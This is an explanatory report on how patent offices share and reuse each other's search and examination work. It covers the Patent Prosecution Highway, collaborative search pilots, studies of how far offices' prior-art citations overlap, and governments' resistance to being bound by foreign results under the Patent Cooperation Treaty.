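Timing rules out some applications, because the first office has to reach a favourable result before the second begins its examination, and an office with a long queue often cannot. Applicants can sometimes speed up the first office by using accelerated examination. In Japan, among applications that reached the request stage in 2007, those in accelerated examination got a first action in 6.5 months, compared with 29.5 months for the rest. Yamauchi found that applicants who filed in Japan first and then abroad were more likely to use the faster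 procedure than those who came to Japan from elsewhere, apparently because they wanted a Japanese result to use in other countries. A favourable opinion under the PCT also helps because it usually arrives early. A long queue at the second office leaves more time to make a request and makes faster treatment more valuable, so the PPH is most attractive where ordinary examination is slow.

The requirement to match claims deters other applicants. In the United States, an applicant who amends her claims after entering the PPH must certify that they still correspond to what the first office allowed. Without that statement, the office does not treat her reply as a proper response. IPWatchdog gives the example of an applicant who wants to change a claim about detecting whether a device is in use so that it refers to the device's power supply instead. It is hard to be sure that the new wording is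 no broader than the old. She cannot withdraw from the PPH, and the office suggests that she file a continuation, a further application based on the same invention.

A reader of the article replied that a continuation was a workable way around the rule, so there must be some other reason for the low numbers. The US figures partly support this. Only 16.1% of PPH applications in 2024 had a continuation, compared with 23.3% of other applications, so there is no sign that the rule led PPH applicants to file more continuations. But applicants who were worried about the rule may never have entered the PPH.

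Some applicants do not want a quick answer. Studies that Yamauchi reviews found that companies delay examination to hold back competitors, or prolong it to keep the chance to amend their claims. INPI saw the same incentive to delay in Brazil, where a patent owner can claim compensation for copying that took place after the application was published. Even a weak application can therefore discourage competitors while it is pending.

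The US office has begun asking some applicants whether they want their applications examined yet. Under its *PCT Informed Examination Request Pilot Program* (2026), USPTO selects applications that came through the treaty and refers the applicants to the international search results. They can proceed or wait 12 months, and USPTO warns that an application will be abandoned if the applicant does not reply properly and on time. Like Brazil's office, USPTO is using an existing search to shorten the queue before its own examiner starts work.

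A few offices have capped the number of requests they accept. Brazil at first accepted at most 400 PPH requests a year, and no more than one per applicant per month. It later raised the annual limit to 800 and then, by 2025, to 3,200, according to Chambers' *BPTO’s Performance and Statistical Landscape in 2025*.

Offices also save less through the PPH when their examiners repeat the search. The USPTO notice that extended the pilot says that the later examiner can "utilize and augment" the earlier results, "potentially reducing duplication of effort". But about two-thirds of PPH applications in 2024 were not approved in the American examiner's first letter, even though another office had already found the claims allowable. Some of those letters would have dealt with matters of form or differences in US law, and others would have cited documents from a new search. Brazil avoided that work by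 forbidding its examiners to search again. American examiners still do much of it, and the applicant mainly benefits from being examined sooner.

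## Do different patent offices find the same things?

An American examiner who repeats a Japanese search wastes her time if she finds the same documents, but she may prevent an invalid patent if she finds an agricultural bulletin that the Japanese examiner missed. Patent offices have run several experiments that show how often each happens, and economists have compared the documents that different offices cite against the same invention.

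### One search with four reviewers

The most thorough experiment was the third pilot of collaborative search under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. The five largest offices agreed on its framework in June 2016 and took applications from July 2018 through June 2020. Applicants volunteered their own applications. The pilot followed the 2010 pilot's procedure, except that the main examiner, who drafted the report, received contributions from peer examiners at four other offices instead of two. According to WIPO's *Collaborative Search and Examination (CS&E)*, the final report did not mention or explain any differences of opinion, but applicants could read the peers' contributions separately.

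The offices handled 468 applications in this way. Applicants wrote 413 of them in English, and about half concerned physics or electricity, so the sample does not represent international applications in general.

X marks a document that counts against a claim on its own, and Y marks one that counts against a claim in combination with other documents. Two other letters matter for the results. E marks a patent application filed earlier but published on or after the new application's international filing date, and A marks background that does not threaten the claims.

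The European Patent Office's *IP5 PCT Collaborative Search and Examination* (2022) compares the main examiners' drafts with the final reports. Of the final reports, 70% contained new citations and 53% contained additional X, Y or E citations. The average number of citations rose from 6.1 to 8.1. If all four peers contributed every time, each added about half a document per application.

The office warned that new citations are "not necessarily an indication of enhanced quality". Suppose the main examiner's draft cites the 1998 gel valve and the plumbing manual against the Osaka engineer's broadest claim. If a Korean peer adds a second manual that also recommends return springs, the report has one more Y citation, but the claim still fails for the same reason.

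The drafts with only A citations are more revealing, because in these the main examiner had found nothing that counted against the claims. They made up 12.8% of all drafts, or about 60 applications. The share was "4 per cent lower" in the final reports. If that means percentage points, the peers turned about 19 of the 60 clean reports into unfavourable ones, either by finding a damaging document or by persuading the main examiner to take a known one more seriously. Without the peers, those applicants would have gone on to the national offices with unjustified confidence.

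In 2021 WIPO surveyed the participants, and 88% of those who replied rated the scheme as beneficial or highly beneficial. They had received it free of charge, as Mondaq noted when the pilot began. The survey also asked whether they would pay a fee equal to the five offices' combined search fees. Among those who gave a view either way, people who would probably not pay outnumbered people who would by two to one. Applicants may not be the best judges of what the extra searches are worth, though. They would pay for the searches, but when a search finds a document that destroys a weak patent, their competitors and the public benefit.

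The heads of the five offices received the final assessment in June 2023 and decided not to adopt the scheme in its current form. The European Patent Office's *Проведение совместного поиска и экспертизы в рамках РСТ силами ведомств группы IP5* (2024), the Russian version of the final report, gives two reasons. The offices could not agree on how to set the fee, and they had trouble handling some applications, especially those that covered more than one invention. The offices did conclude that collaboration had enriched the search reports and that they had learned about one another's practices.

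They also stopped following the 468 applications through the national offices. By June 2022 most still had no final decision. The final report therefore has figures on what the peers added to the search reports, but none on whether the additions changed any patents or saved later examiners any work.

### What an international search misses

One office carries out an ordinary international search, and later examiners often cite earlier patents that it left out. In *Obstacles to prior art searching by the trilateral patent offices*, Wada (2016) measured how much the first search left out by collecting the earlier patents that examiners cited at any stage and checking which were already in the international search report. The study covers 97,828 inventions with priority dates from 2002 to 2005, each of which went through one international application and then to the US, European and Japanese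 offices.

International search reports listed about 39% of the patents cited either in those reports or later by national examiners. For example, if the report on an invention listed three patents and national examiners later added five more, the report would have listed three of the eight, or 38%.

Not all of the other 61% were missed by mistake. Applicants often amend their claims after the international search, and a new claim can make new documents relevant. Information also has more time to reach later examiners. The US data did not separate documents that defeat a claim from background documents, so many of the missing patents may have been unimportant. On the other hand, the data exclude patents that all three offices overlooked, as well as non-patent publications such as manuals and journals. The 39% is best read as the overlap between an early search and everything that examiners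 found later.

Wada found that searches by the European office were more likely to miss patents that originated in Japan. For applications from Japan, the searches included Japanese patents more often and American ones less often. Examiners found older and frequently cited patents more easily, and had more trouble with applications that contained many claims or covered several technical fields. Searches were more complete in pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and organic chemistry, perhaps because applicants in these fields search thoroughly before they file.

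Wada compares an examiner to a coastal radar station, which cannot detect ships beyond the horizon. Examiners train and work locally and read the local language, so each office is best at finding local prior art. A second office's search can add to the first if their horizons differ, but otherwise it mostly duplicates it.

The offices also differed in how complete their searches were. The European office had the best reputation, and American applicants who chose it over their own office received more complete reports, even after Wada corrected for which applicants chose it. For Japanese applicants, the advantage disappeared after the same correction. The applications are old, and machine translation has since made foreign patents much easier to search, so the language barriers are probably lower now.

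### Different documents, similar objections

Many of the patents in that study may have been cited only as background. *The Choice of Examiner Patent Citations for Refusals* (Wada, 2018) therefore covers only patents that examiners used as grounds for rejecting claims. Its sample was 43,207 inventions with priority dates from 2003 to 2010, all of which had faced such objections at all three offices. The offices' tests for novelty and inventive step are very similar, so one might expect their examiners to rely on much the same patents.

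US and European examiners often relied on different patents. *When do the USPTO examiners cite as the EPO examiners?* (Wada, 2020) found that only about 20% of the patents US examiners relied on matched an X or Y citation at the European office. The mismatch was greater for more complex applications.

The 20% figure overstates how much the offices disagree, because an examiner needs only enough evidence to support an objection and can stop searching once she has it. An American examiner might cite the 1998 gel valve while a European colleague cites a German patent that describes much the same valve. This would count as a disagreement in the comparison, even though the engineer would have to answer the same objection at both offices.

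From September 2009 to the end of 2010, the Korean and US offices ran a pilot called SHARE (Strategic Handling of Applications for Rapid Examination) to see how useful one office's results were to examiners at the other. It covered semiconductors and fuel cells, two fields in which many inventors file in both countries. The first office searched and examined each application, and an examiner at the second office then evaluated the results. The pilot included 344 applications but produced only 175 evaluations, mostly because the second office had often examined the application before the first one did.

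The Korean and US patent offices' *SHARE Pilot Summary Report* (KIPO and USPTO, 2012) gives examiners' answers to questions about the first office's work. Examiners considered the first office's documents in about half of the applications and used its results in over 60%. They found its search strategy at least somewhat useful in about 56%, but its reasoning easy to understand in only about 40%. They searched again in 95% of cases.

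The two offices did not regard the 95% as a bad result. They explained that examiners had reasons for searching again that were unrelated to the quality of the first search, such as their own office's rules. The USPTO's director, David Kappos, said in the announcement (USPTO, 2012) that the study had shown that "work sharing benefits are real and useful". The study does support the claim that work sharing is useful, but the pilot did not time the examiners, and a scheme in which nearly everyone searches again cannot have eliminated much searching.

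The report also concluded that examiners found "the same or similar references" whichever approach they took. This is hard to reconcile with Wada's 20% unless "similar" is meant broadly, for example so that the two valve patents would count. The Korean and US offices were also working in only two fields, and their examiners could see the earlier results. If the second search usually found equivalent documents, much of it was wasted effort.

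Petit, van Pottelsberghe and Gimeno-Fabra (2021) found that patent offices did less work when another office had already processed the application. The largest reductions were 37% in technology classes searched (the categories into which offices sort patents), 33% in citations produced, and 43% in communications sent to applicants. Up to 70% of the citations still duplicated earlier work, but copying a document from an earlier report takes far less time than finding it again. Examiners seem to save more work when the earlier results come through the Patent Cooperation Treaty.

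### Missed evidence and different law

Two offices can reach opposite decisions on the irrigation valve for several reasons. The Tokyo examiner may allow the claim because she never saw the agricultural bulletin that leads her American colleague to reject it. Or both examiners may have the bulletin but disagree about whether an engineer would have found the remaining step obvious. The law may also differ, as it does between the US and Australia on whether a document marked E can make an invention obvious.

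A second search helps only if the first examiner lacked a document. If the examiners have the same evidence but weigh it differently, or apply different rules, more searching will not resolve their disagreement. The American and British offices began a work-sharing scheme in November 2010. In its comments to WIPO on the scheme, the American office recommended more work on how the two offices' practices on novelty and obviousness differ, so that examiners could reuse each other's results more effectively. SHARE had also found that examiners often applied the same document differently.

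Researchers measure disagreement by comparing different offices' decisions on the same invention, because otherwise one office might grant more patents only because it receives better applications. The economists Palangkaraya, Webster and Jensen have done a series of such studies. Their *Misclassification between patent offices* (2011) estimates how often examiners at the European and Japanese offices get the decision wrong, using a proxy for inventive step to predict the correct decision. By this measure, an application that deserved a patent had a 6.1% chance of being refused, and one that did not had a 9.8% chance of being granted.

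If each office made errors at these rates independently, the two would disagree on about 11% of the good applications and 18% of the bad ones. Yamauchi's estimate of disagreement between the same two offices was 42% when the Japanese examiner did not have the European search report. The comparison is rough because the samples and methods differ, but it suggests that occasional errors explain only part of the disagreement.

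Missing information could explain much of the remaining disagreement, since most of the disagreement in Yamauchi's study disappeared when the European report reached the Japanese examiners in time. Sharing documents would not have removed disagreement caused by a difference in law. But the Japanese examiners also received the European examiners' opinions, and some of the agreement may have come from deferring to them.

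The same group of economists also concluded that offices favour local applicants over foreign ones. Wada suggests that local differences in knowledge may contribute to this, as well as prejudice. Such differences would not obviously have this effect, because an examiner who knows the local literature best should find more to cite against local inventors, whose work tends to build on it.

A patent office may consistently demand too little inventiveness, or it may sometimes grant patents that fall below its own threshold. *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster, 2016) separates these two faults by using "twin" applications, in which several offices examine the same invention. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell from a high number of invalid patents which fault is responsible. A better search can correct individual mistakes but cannot raise a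 low threshold.

Lei and Wright (2009) examined another possible cause in the United States. Examiners may grant weak patents because they do not know the applications are weak, or because the office's rules and incentives encourage them to satisfy applicants. To investigate, Lei and Wright measured the share of prior art that US examiners had missed on inventions that also went to the European office. If incentives are to blame, sending the examiner another search report may change very little.

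Even when every office grants a patent, the patents may differ in scope. Nightingale (2016) reported on a comparison of nearly 500 applications that inventors had filed in identical form in the United States, Europe and Australia. All three offices regularly narrowed the claims before granting them. The US office did so significantly more often than the European one, and both did so significantly more often than the Australian one. A study that records only grants and refusals would count many of these cases as agreement, even though a product that infringes the Australian patent might not infringe the US one.

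### How much a second search is worth

Suppose one document would defeat an application's main claim. The first examiner finds it with probability *p*. If she misses it, the second examiner finds it with probability *q*. The chance that both miss it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If the first search finds 70% of decisive documents (*p* = 0.7) and the second finds 30% of those the first missed (*q* = 0.3), both examiners miss 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of the documents. With the first search alone, 30% would be missed. So for every hundred applications that have a decisive document, the second search prevents nine wrong results. That number depends heavily on *q*.

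| Share of missed documents that the second search finds (*q*) | Decisive documents that both searches miss, with *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 70% | 9% |

The bottom row shows what an office would expect if it assumed the second examiner was as good as the first and their mistakes were unrelated. That assumption is usually too optimistic, for both a second patent search and a repeat test of an AI model.

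The values 0.7 and 0.3 are only illustrations, but the five-office pilot gives a rough idea of *q*. Four peers together seem to have found damaging documents for about 19 of the 60 applications with clean drafts. Nobody knows how many of the 60 had such a document to find. If half did, the peers found one for nearly two-thirds of those applications, which implies a *q* of about 0.22 for each examiner if the four worked independently.

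One reason for a low *q* is that the documents the first examiner misses tend to be hard to find. A patent may use unusual terms, be in an unexpected technical class or exist only in a language that neither examiner reads. If both examiners search the same databases in the same way, the second will probably miss it too. She has a better chance if she can search something the first could not, such as a local collection of agricultural bulletins.

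Closer cooperation can therefore make a second search less valuable. The European and US offices have developed a joint patent classification system, which Wada expects to make their examiners cite more of the same documents. A shared system should make each office's results easier for the other to use, but if examiners at both offices look in the same categories, they are more likely to overlook the same documents.

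Seeing the first report can reduce *q* as well. Wada compares the second examiner to a journal referee who has already read another referee's review. She may accept its conclusions and do less work herself, or she may use the time saved to look for something the first referee missed. In Wada's data, US examiners were more likely to rely on the same patents as their European colleagues once the European search report was out. This shows that they used the report, but not that they stopped looking elsewhere. Petit and colleagues found that later offices search fewer technology classes, which suggests that many examiners do stop.

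An office can also choose which applications to search a second time. Suppose there are 1,000 applications, half of which have a decisive document against them. With *p* at 0.7, the first search finds 350 of the 500 documents and leaves 650 applications with clean reports, 150 of them wrongly. With *q* at 0.3, a second search of all 1,000 applications would catch 45 of those 150, or one for every 22 searches. Searching only the 650 clean ones again would catch the same 45, or one for every 14 searches. When the first examiner has found a document that defeats the claim, the second can read it and check the reasoning, and has little need to search again.

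This makes the American examiners' repeated searches under the PPH easier to defend, because a missed document does the most harm when the first office has already reached a favourable result. Brazil's ban on further searching, by contrast, fixed *q* at zero for every application with a foreign search, including those for which the foreign office had found nothing.

In the 2015 US collaborative search pilot with Japan, the second examiner saw the first one's results before she began, as Foley & Lardner's *Improving Patent Quality With International Collaborative Search Pilot Programs* explains, but in the pilot with South Korea she did not. Managing IP's *US Patents* notes that the pilots accepted only applications for a single invention, which avoided one of the difficulties that later arose in the five-office scheme.

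USPTO's *Extension of, and New Combined Petition Option for Participation in, the Expanded* (2023) extended the programme with both partners to speed up examination and give applicants "more comprehensive prior art" by combining the offices' expertise. The Korean method probably serves the second aim better because neither examiner can be influenced by the other's findings, but it saves no work. The Japanese method lets the second examiner skip what the first has already covered, and its value depends on whether she uses the time saved to search elsewhere.

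## How do patent offices decide whose work to trust?

Patent offices seldom know how often another office's examiners miss a decisive document. If an American examiner knew this about Japanese examiners, she could easily decide when to repeat a Japanese search. Offices mostly use indirect evidence, such as the size of the other office's staff and the procedures it follows, although a few have compared searches directly.

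### Becoming an international searching authority

Offices that want to search under the Patent Cooperation Treaty face the most formal test. At the conference that founded the treaty, one proposal described having several searching authorities as a temporary step toward a single one. According to WIPO, Brazil suggested instead that any national office could qualify if it met minimum requirements, especially for staff and documents. Those requirements matter because there are now 25 authorities.

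WIPO's *Process and Requirements for Appointment and Extension of Appointment* (2025) gives the current rule, in force since 1 January 2026. An authority must have:

- at least 100 full-time employees with the technical qualifications to carry out searches;
- its own patents and published applications available for other authorities to consult;
- access to the "minimum documentation", a collection that every authority must be able to search;
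- a quality management system, meaning set procedures for doing the work, checking it and correcting faults, with arrangements for internal review;
- an appointment to carry out international preliminary examination, a further stage that the treaty offers applicants.

The minimum documentation covers patents and applications published since 1920 that offices have made available in the required form, plus an agreed list of other literature. According to WIPO, the previous version of the rule also required staff who could understand the languages in which the collection was written or translated. The new version omits this requirement, presumably because examiners now have machine translation.

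All five conditions concern what an office has or how it is organised. An office with 100 engineers and a complete database could still search badly, and the rule sets no limit on how many relevant documents its examiners may miss.

The treaty's members decide on each appointment after taking advice from an expert committee. They strongly recommend that a candidate first ask an existing authority to help assess whether it is ready. The candidate needs only to have "fully planned" its quality management system because, as WIPO explains, the system cannot operate until the office starts work as an authority. The members also prefer the candidate to have a similar system for its national work.

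By the time an appointment comes up for renewal, the authority has done years of international searches. But the renewal form mainly covers the same minimum requirements, and it omits the partner office's assessment that a new candidate can supply. In February 2026 the committee had 25 renewals and Mexico's application to consider. Its session was scheduled to open on 2 February and ended on the 3rd, when it recommended renewing every authority, according to WIPO's *PCT Committee Strengthens Global Search and Examination Framework for Users*. The members renewed them all in July. Perhaps all 25 deserved it, but a mediocre searcher would probably also have passed a review based on these forms.

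### Checking procedures

The rules on quality management grew out of a British proposal. According to WIPO's *PCT Quality Framework Task Force*, a working group considered both a set of quality criteria and a mechanism for reviewing whether authorities met them. Under the resulting framework, each authority mainly reviews itself. It must check its searches against common guidelines, collect data on them and verify that its corrections work. WIPO's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* call consistency "crucial to the unqualified acceptance of an Authority's work product by other Offices".

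Every authority reports on its system each year, and WIPO publishes the reports. The Canadian office's *Report on Quality Management Systems* (CIPO, 2025) follows the standard template, in which an authority marks its own compliance with each requirement as full, partial or absent. The requirements include having a procedure for complaints and recording the databases and keywords used in each search. CIPO also pays outside auditors, who examined its system in March 2025 against ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, and found no failures to conform. Such an audit can show that examiners follow the office's procedures, but the auditors do not repeat the prior art searches.

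Authorities can also discuss their systems with each other in voluntary "paired reviews". Each authority used to review one office and be reviewed by another, but WIPO's *Meeting of International Authorities under the PCT* (2025) reports that a single two-way discussion has replaced this. Participants liked the flexibility and said that the discussions had increased understanding, trust and cooperation. The new format is easier to arrange but less like an inspection. Two offices can come to trust each other after a friendly conversation about procedures without looking at each other's searches.

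Some internal checks do cover the searches. Managers at Australia's patent office review some work before it goes to the applicant, so they can correct any mistakes. They take larger samples where they think the risk is higher. The EPO told the same meeting that it had carried out 500,000 reviews of search reports and written opinions.

Outsiders cannot tell from that number how good the searches are. A group of in-house lawyers from companies including Siemens, Bayer, Nokia and Ericsson complained that the EPO no longer put full search and examination ahead of granting patents quickly. Managing IP's *EPO under fire from staff reps amid IPQC criticisms* reports that a committee representing the office's own staff backed their claim that quality was declining. Both groups have an interest in the matter, since companies suffer from competitors' weak patents and examiners may want more time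 for each file. A later office choosing between their account and the EPO's would learn more from a sample of searches checked by someone else.

### Comparing the searches themselves

The three patent offices in the Vancouver Group rely on each other's work where possible and check it through an Inter-Office Quality Audit Program. They review one another's work on equivalent applications, so the audits cover how two offices handled the same invention as well as whether they followed procedures. Canada shares its search strategies with its partners during the audits. WIPO's account of the programme gives no results, so it is hard to say how often the audits find serious mistakes.

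The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Patent search quality* (2013) describes two ways of comparing British searches with the EPO's. In the first, a British examiner who notices an equivalent European application counts the damaging documents that only one of the two searches found, then records how many of them she cites in her own examination. The table gives averages per application.

| Documents marked X or Y | 2008–2012 (1,471 applications) | Early 2013 (144 applications) |
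|---|---|---|
| Found only by the EPO | 2.54 | 1.44 |
| Of these, cited by the British examiner | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| Found only by the UK office | 2.02 | 1.05 |
| Of these, cited by the British examiner | 1.56 | 0.89 |

The UK office concluded that its searches were broadly comparable in quality to the EPO's, and that the proportions of documents examiners cited had stayed remarkably consistent. The second conclusion is doubtful, because British examiners cited 48% of the EPO's extra documents in the earlier period and only 24% in early 2013, while the share of their own office's documents that they cited rose from 77% to 85%. The small 2013 sample may explain some of the change.

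The office acknowledged a bias in the method. British examiners have a colleague's notes on why each document from their own office's search matters, but no such notes for documents from the EPO's search, so they are more likely to cite documents from their own. Even so, for every three applications in 2013, they cited about one document that the EPO's search had found and their own office's had missed.

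The second comparison, which began in 2005, deals with relevance more directly. A script finds recent pairs of British and European searches on the same invention, and a senior manager or specialist examiner in Britain judges which is better. The reviewers rated 113 of 315 pairs as equal. They judged the European search better in 90 pairs (36 significantly, 54 marginally) and the British search better in 112 (35 significantly, 77 marginally).

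Of these instruments, this comparison comes closest to measuring search quality directly, and it supports reliance with some caution. The two offices looked about equally good overall, but in more than a fifth of cases one search was significantly better than the other, so an office with a good average can still be a risky source for a particular application. The judges all worked for one of the two offices. A fairer test would use examiners from a third office who did not know which office had done each search. The comparison also could not detect documents that both offices missed, which may be common because the offices used the same search software and classification system.

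WIPO also publishes statistics on the characteristics of international search reports, such as how often they cite literature other than patents. The idea goes back at least to 2012, when the EPO proposed studying such characteristics to develop indicators, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Talks Ongoing To Raise Quality Of International Patents* (2012). An authority that cites few journal articles in chemistry might want to find out why. But a report can cite ten articles and miss the one that matters, so the statistics are more useful for finding questions to ask than for ranking offices.

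### What a reused search is worth in fees

An office can also show how much it values an earlier search by charging less for its own. Under a Spanish patent law of 1986, the office refunded some or all of its search fee when it could base its report wholly or partly on an international one. The refund was 25, 50, 75 or 100%, depending on how much the international report covered. If the report covered all the claims on the irrigation valve, the engineer might have got the whole fee back. If she had added claims to a moisture sensor that the international examiner had not searched, she might have received half. Spain replaced the 1986 law in 2017, and the refund may not have survived in the same form.

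The Spanish method values each report separately, whereas the EPO gives more weight to who did the search. The EPO skips its supplementary search when it did the international search itself, and it has charged less for a supplementary search when certain other European offices did the international one. Such a discount is the same for a careless report as for an excellent one from the same office.

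The EPO also searches for national offices that ask it to, and did so 28,493 times in 2022, mostly for France and Italy. An applicant who later files at the EPO can pay a lower search fee if the office can reuse the earlier search. The EPO's *Working agreements on search co-operation* (2023) sets out how the office calculated the price it proposed to charge for these searches from 2024 to 2026. A search cost it €3,914, and 43.5% of the applications it searched never went beyond the national office. Another 16.4% came back as European applications and 40.1% as international ones, for which it used its ordinary search fees of €1,460 and €1,775:

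3,914 × 0.435 + 1,460 × 0.164 + 1,775 × 0.401 ≈ €2,654

It then deducted 7%, or €186, because the national offices screen out applications with serious defects and classify most of the rest. This left a price of €2,468. Like the Spanish refund, the deduction is an estimate of the effort saved by another office's work. Neither amount would show that the earlier examiner had overlooked the agricultural bulletin.

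### Exchanging examiners

Seven of the offices that answered WIPO's questionnaire in 2017, including those of Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, said they exchanged examiners with other offices. During these exchanges, examiners discuss each office's practice and sometimes work through cases together. Before the Korean and American offices began SHARE, their work-sharing pilot, Korean examiners visited the US office, and each side presented its search and examination methods. The two offices said they came to understand each other's rules and procedures better.

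An exchange can help an examiner interpret a foreign report. For example, a US examiner who knows how Korean examiners judge obviousness can tell whether a Korean objection would also hold under US law. Exchanges are much less useful for judging whether the Korean search was thorough. The US office nevertheless saw them as one element of successful work-sharing.

### How Singapore stopped accepting foreign grants

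Singapore once let applicants obtain a patent without any local examination of whether the invention was new or inventive. Under its "foreign route", an applicant could rely on a corresponding patent that one of several approved foreign offices had granted or allowed, or on a fully positive international report. The applicant then requested a "supplementary examination", for which the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS) charged no fee. Bird & Bird's *Closure of Foreign Route from 1 January 2020* (2019) says that many applicants considered this the cheaper option. The route also gave them longer to decide, as Wrays' *Changes to the Singaporean Examination Pathway* gives its deadline as 54 months from the international filing date, compared with 36 for a local examination.

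Each claim in Singapore had to be related to a claim in the foreign application, much as in the Patent Prosecution Highway, but IPOS also accepted the foreign examiner's conclusion on novelty and inventive step.

In 2014 the treaty's members appointed IPOS as an international searching authority, which required it to have at least 100 qualified staff. The next year IPOS announced that it would close the foreign route to applications filed from 1 January 2017. Yusarn Audrey's *Updates to the Singapore Patents Regime* says IPOS later moved the date to 1 January 2020. On that day the route closed to new applications, including international ones, and to divisional applications, which split off part of an earlier application, even if the earlier one dated from before 2020. Other applications filed by the end of 2019 could still use it. Given the 54-month deadline, some applicants could have asked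 for a supplementary examination as late as mid-2024.

The change was meant to improve the quality of Singapore's patents and increase confidence in its patent system, according to Conventus Law (2020). Wrays adds that IPOS wanted more consistent examination, so that all its patents would meet local requirements and fewer would be invalid. This concern is reasonable, because a foreign examiner applies her own country's law and has no duty to consider Singapore's. IPOS had also shown by then that it had the staff to search and examine applications itself, so the timing suggests it made the change partly because it needed foreign conclusions less than a smaller office would.

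The clearest effect on applicants was a higher cost, since they now have to pay for a substantive examination in Singapore and may have to answer objections there. It is harder to tell whether the change has reduced the number of invalid patents. Singapore would need to compare patents from the two systems that courts or examiners later reviewed, but owners rarely have to defend a patent's validity.

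IPOS still offers an examination based on the search results from an international application or a corresponding foreign application. An examiner in Singapore could therefore start with the 1998 patent and the plumbing manual that her colleague in Tokyo had found, but she would have to decide for herself whether they made the valve obvious.

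## Why have governments refused to be bound by each other's patent results?

Singapore could close its foreign route by changing its own law, because no treaty obliged it to accept foreign patents. In 1970, governments wrote the same freedom into the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which now has more than 150 members. Several governments have since resisted proposals that seemed to weaken it, including one that would only have changed the order in which examiners take applications.

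### What the treaty reserves

Under Article 27(5), the main reservation in the Patent Cooperation Treaty, each country remains free to set "such substantive conditions of patentability as it desires". These conditions are the tests for the invention itself, as opposed to rules about the form of the application. The treaty's own definition of prior art applies only to the international procedure, and national examiners use the definition in their own country's law.

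Other articles limit what an examiner may conclude in international preliminary examination, an optional stage after the search in which the applicant can answer objections and amend her claims. Under Article 33(1), the examiner gives "a preliminary and non-binding opinion" on whether the invention appears new, inventive and industrially applicable. Article 33(5) lets each country apply additional or different criteria, and Article 35(2) bars the examiner from stating whether the invention seems patentable under any national law.

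If the engineer in Osaka had used this stage, the international examiner could have reported that her arrangement of spring and gel appeared inventive, and cited documents in support. He could not have written that India or Brazil should grant her a patent, and an Indian examiner could have agreed with the whole report and still refused to grant one.

Some rich countries distrusted even this. According to WIPO's *Further Development of the PCT System* (2018), France, Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States, four of the treaty's first 18 members, opted out of preliminary examination, and six later members did the same. All ten had dropped their reservations by 1997. WIPO says they did so because the procedure proved useful and did no harm, though WIPO is not a neutral judge, since the treaty's fees supplied about three-quarters of its income.

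### The patent law treaty that stalled

A foreign opinion would be easier to accept if every country applied the same tests. In 2001, WIPO's members began negotiating a Substantive Patent Law Treaty, which would have set common rules on matters such as prior art, novelty and inventive step. The Tokyo examiner would then have decided the same legal question about the valve as an examiner in New Delhi.

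The disagreement over what the treaty should contain was mainly between developed and developing countries. *WIPO members split on future work on patent law treaty* (Third World Network, 2005) reports that members meeting in June 2005 could not agree on how to continue the work. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, argued that developed countries wanted common standards because their companies own most of the world's patents, and it saw the treaty as a step towards a "universal patent". *WIPO Returns To Substantive Patent Law Talks After 5 Years, With Balance* (New and Mara, 2010) reports that WIPO's patent law committee returned to substantive law only in October 2010. The treaty remains unfinished.

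The dispute also made some countries suspicious of work-sharing. According to an American diplomatic cable republished by Techrights (2011), Eastern European countries suggested adding "work sharing" to the committee's list of topics, and the industrialised countries, which negotiate at WIPO as Group B, supported them. India and Indonesia objected that the subject belonged to another working group and was a form of harmonisation. In another cable, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, American diplomats wrote that some members regarded the patent system itself as a threat to development.

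These accounts come from one side of the argument. Strictly speaking, the objection confuses using another office's work with adopting its country's law, because an examiner can use a Japanese list of documents without applying Japanese law. But conclusions are easier to reuse where the legal tests match, so a government that wants more reuse has a reason to seek more similar laws. India and Indonesia may have been responding to that incentive.

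### The conditions of 2010

WIPO's secretariat proposed a programme for improving the Patent Cooperation Treaty in 2009. Members agreed to continue only if no country would have to accept "substantive patent law harmonisation or harmonisation of national search and examination procedures", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Patent Cooperation Committee To Proceed With Study, With Constraints* (2009). The industrialised countries' own draft, which appears in Knowledge Ecology International's *Proposal of Group B for Recommendation to the PCT Assembly*, had already ruled out harmonising substantive law.

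The secretariat then wrote a study on how the treaty could work better. Fifteen developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Indonesia, replied in WIPO's *Views on the Reform of the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) System* (2010). They rejected any "automatic validity" for international reports and any duty to accept another office's report. They objected partly on grounds of quality, arguing that the study itself had found that national offices could not fully rely on the reports. They also argued that an authority with a backlog and a deadline might search less thoroughly for an international report than for its own patents.

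They also feared a permanent division between a few offices that examine applications and many that merely validate the results. To prevent this, they wanted training, cheaper access to databases and the Committee for Technical Assistance, which Article 51 of the treaty provides for but members had never set up. They thought the backlog had another cause, too many weak applications. They quoted the head of the European Patent Office, who had remarked that hundreds of applications contained cures for baldness, though nobody had yet found one.

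According to WIPO's *Report* (2010), Switzerland replied for Group B that rich and poor countries alike would benefit from better international searches, and that an office could rely on such a search and still look for more documents. Brazil accepted that good international reports could be an important help, especially to small offices. Cuba insisted on the right to review applications independently.

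Contemporary accounts made the two sides sound further apart than they were. Third World Network's *Augment national patent search and examination capacity* (2010) reported that many developing countries were "rejecting outright" any greater reliance. A correspondent in Business Standard's *Letters*, objecting to a similar newspaper article, denied that developing countries had "slammed" the reforms. The official record is closer to the letter. Most of the critics wanted better reports before being asked to rely on them more, and they objected most firmly to being obliged to do so.

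The recommendations that members endorsed in 2010 reflect this. The international authorities were to improve the quality and consistency of their reports, but national offices would keep the right to use them "in whatever way they see fit", under their own laws and policies.

### The attempt to write the PPH into the treaty

In 2012 Britain and the United States proposed adding the Patent Prosecution Highway to the treaty's regulations. National offices would have had to speed up an application if all its claims corresponded to claims that an international examiner had found new, inventive and industrially applicable. An office whose law did not permit this could have opted out by giving notice.

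The members debated a revised version in May 2013. *Report on the 6th Meeting of the PCT working group* (Erk, 2013), written for FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, records the positions. Brazil argued that the change was too large for an amendment to the regulations and required a diplomatic conference, where governments revise treaties. It also pointed out that only about 20 countries had joined the PPH, while the treaty had more than 100 members. India saw the proposal as an attempt to harmonise national examination. Third World Network objected to putting an arrangement among some members into a treaty that covered all of them.

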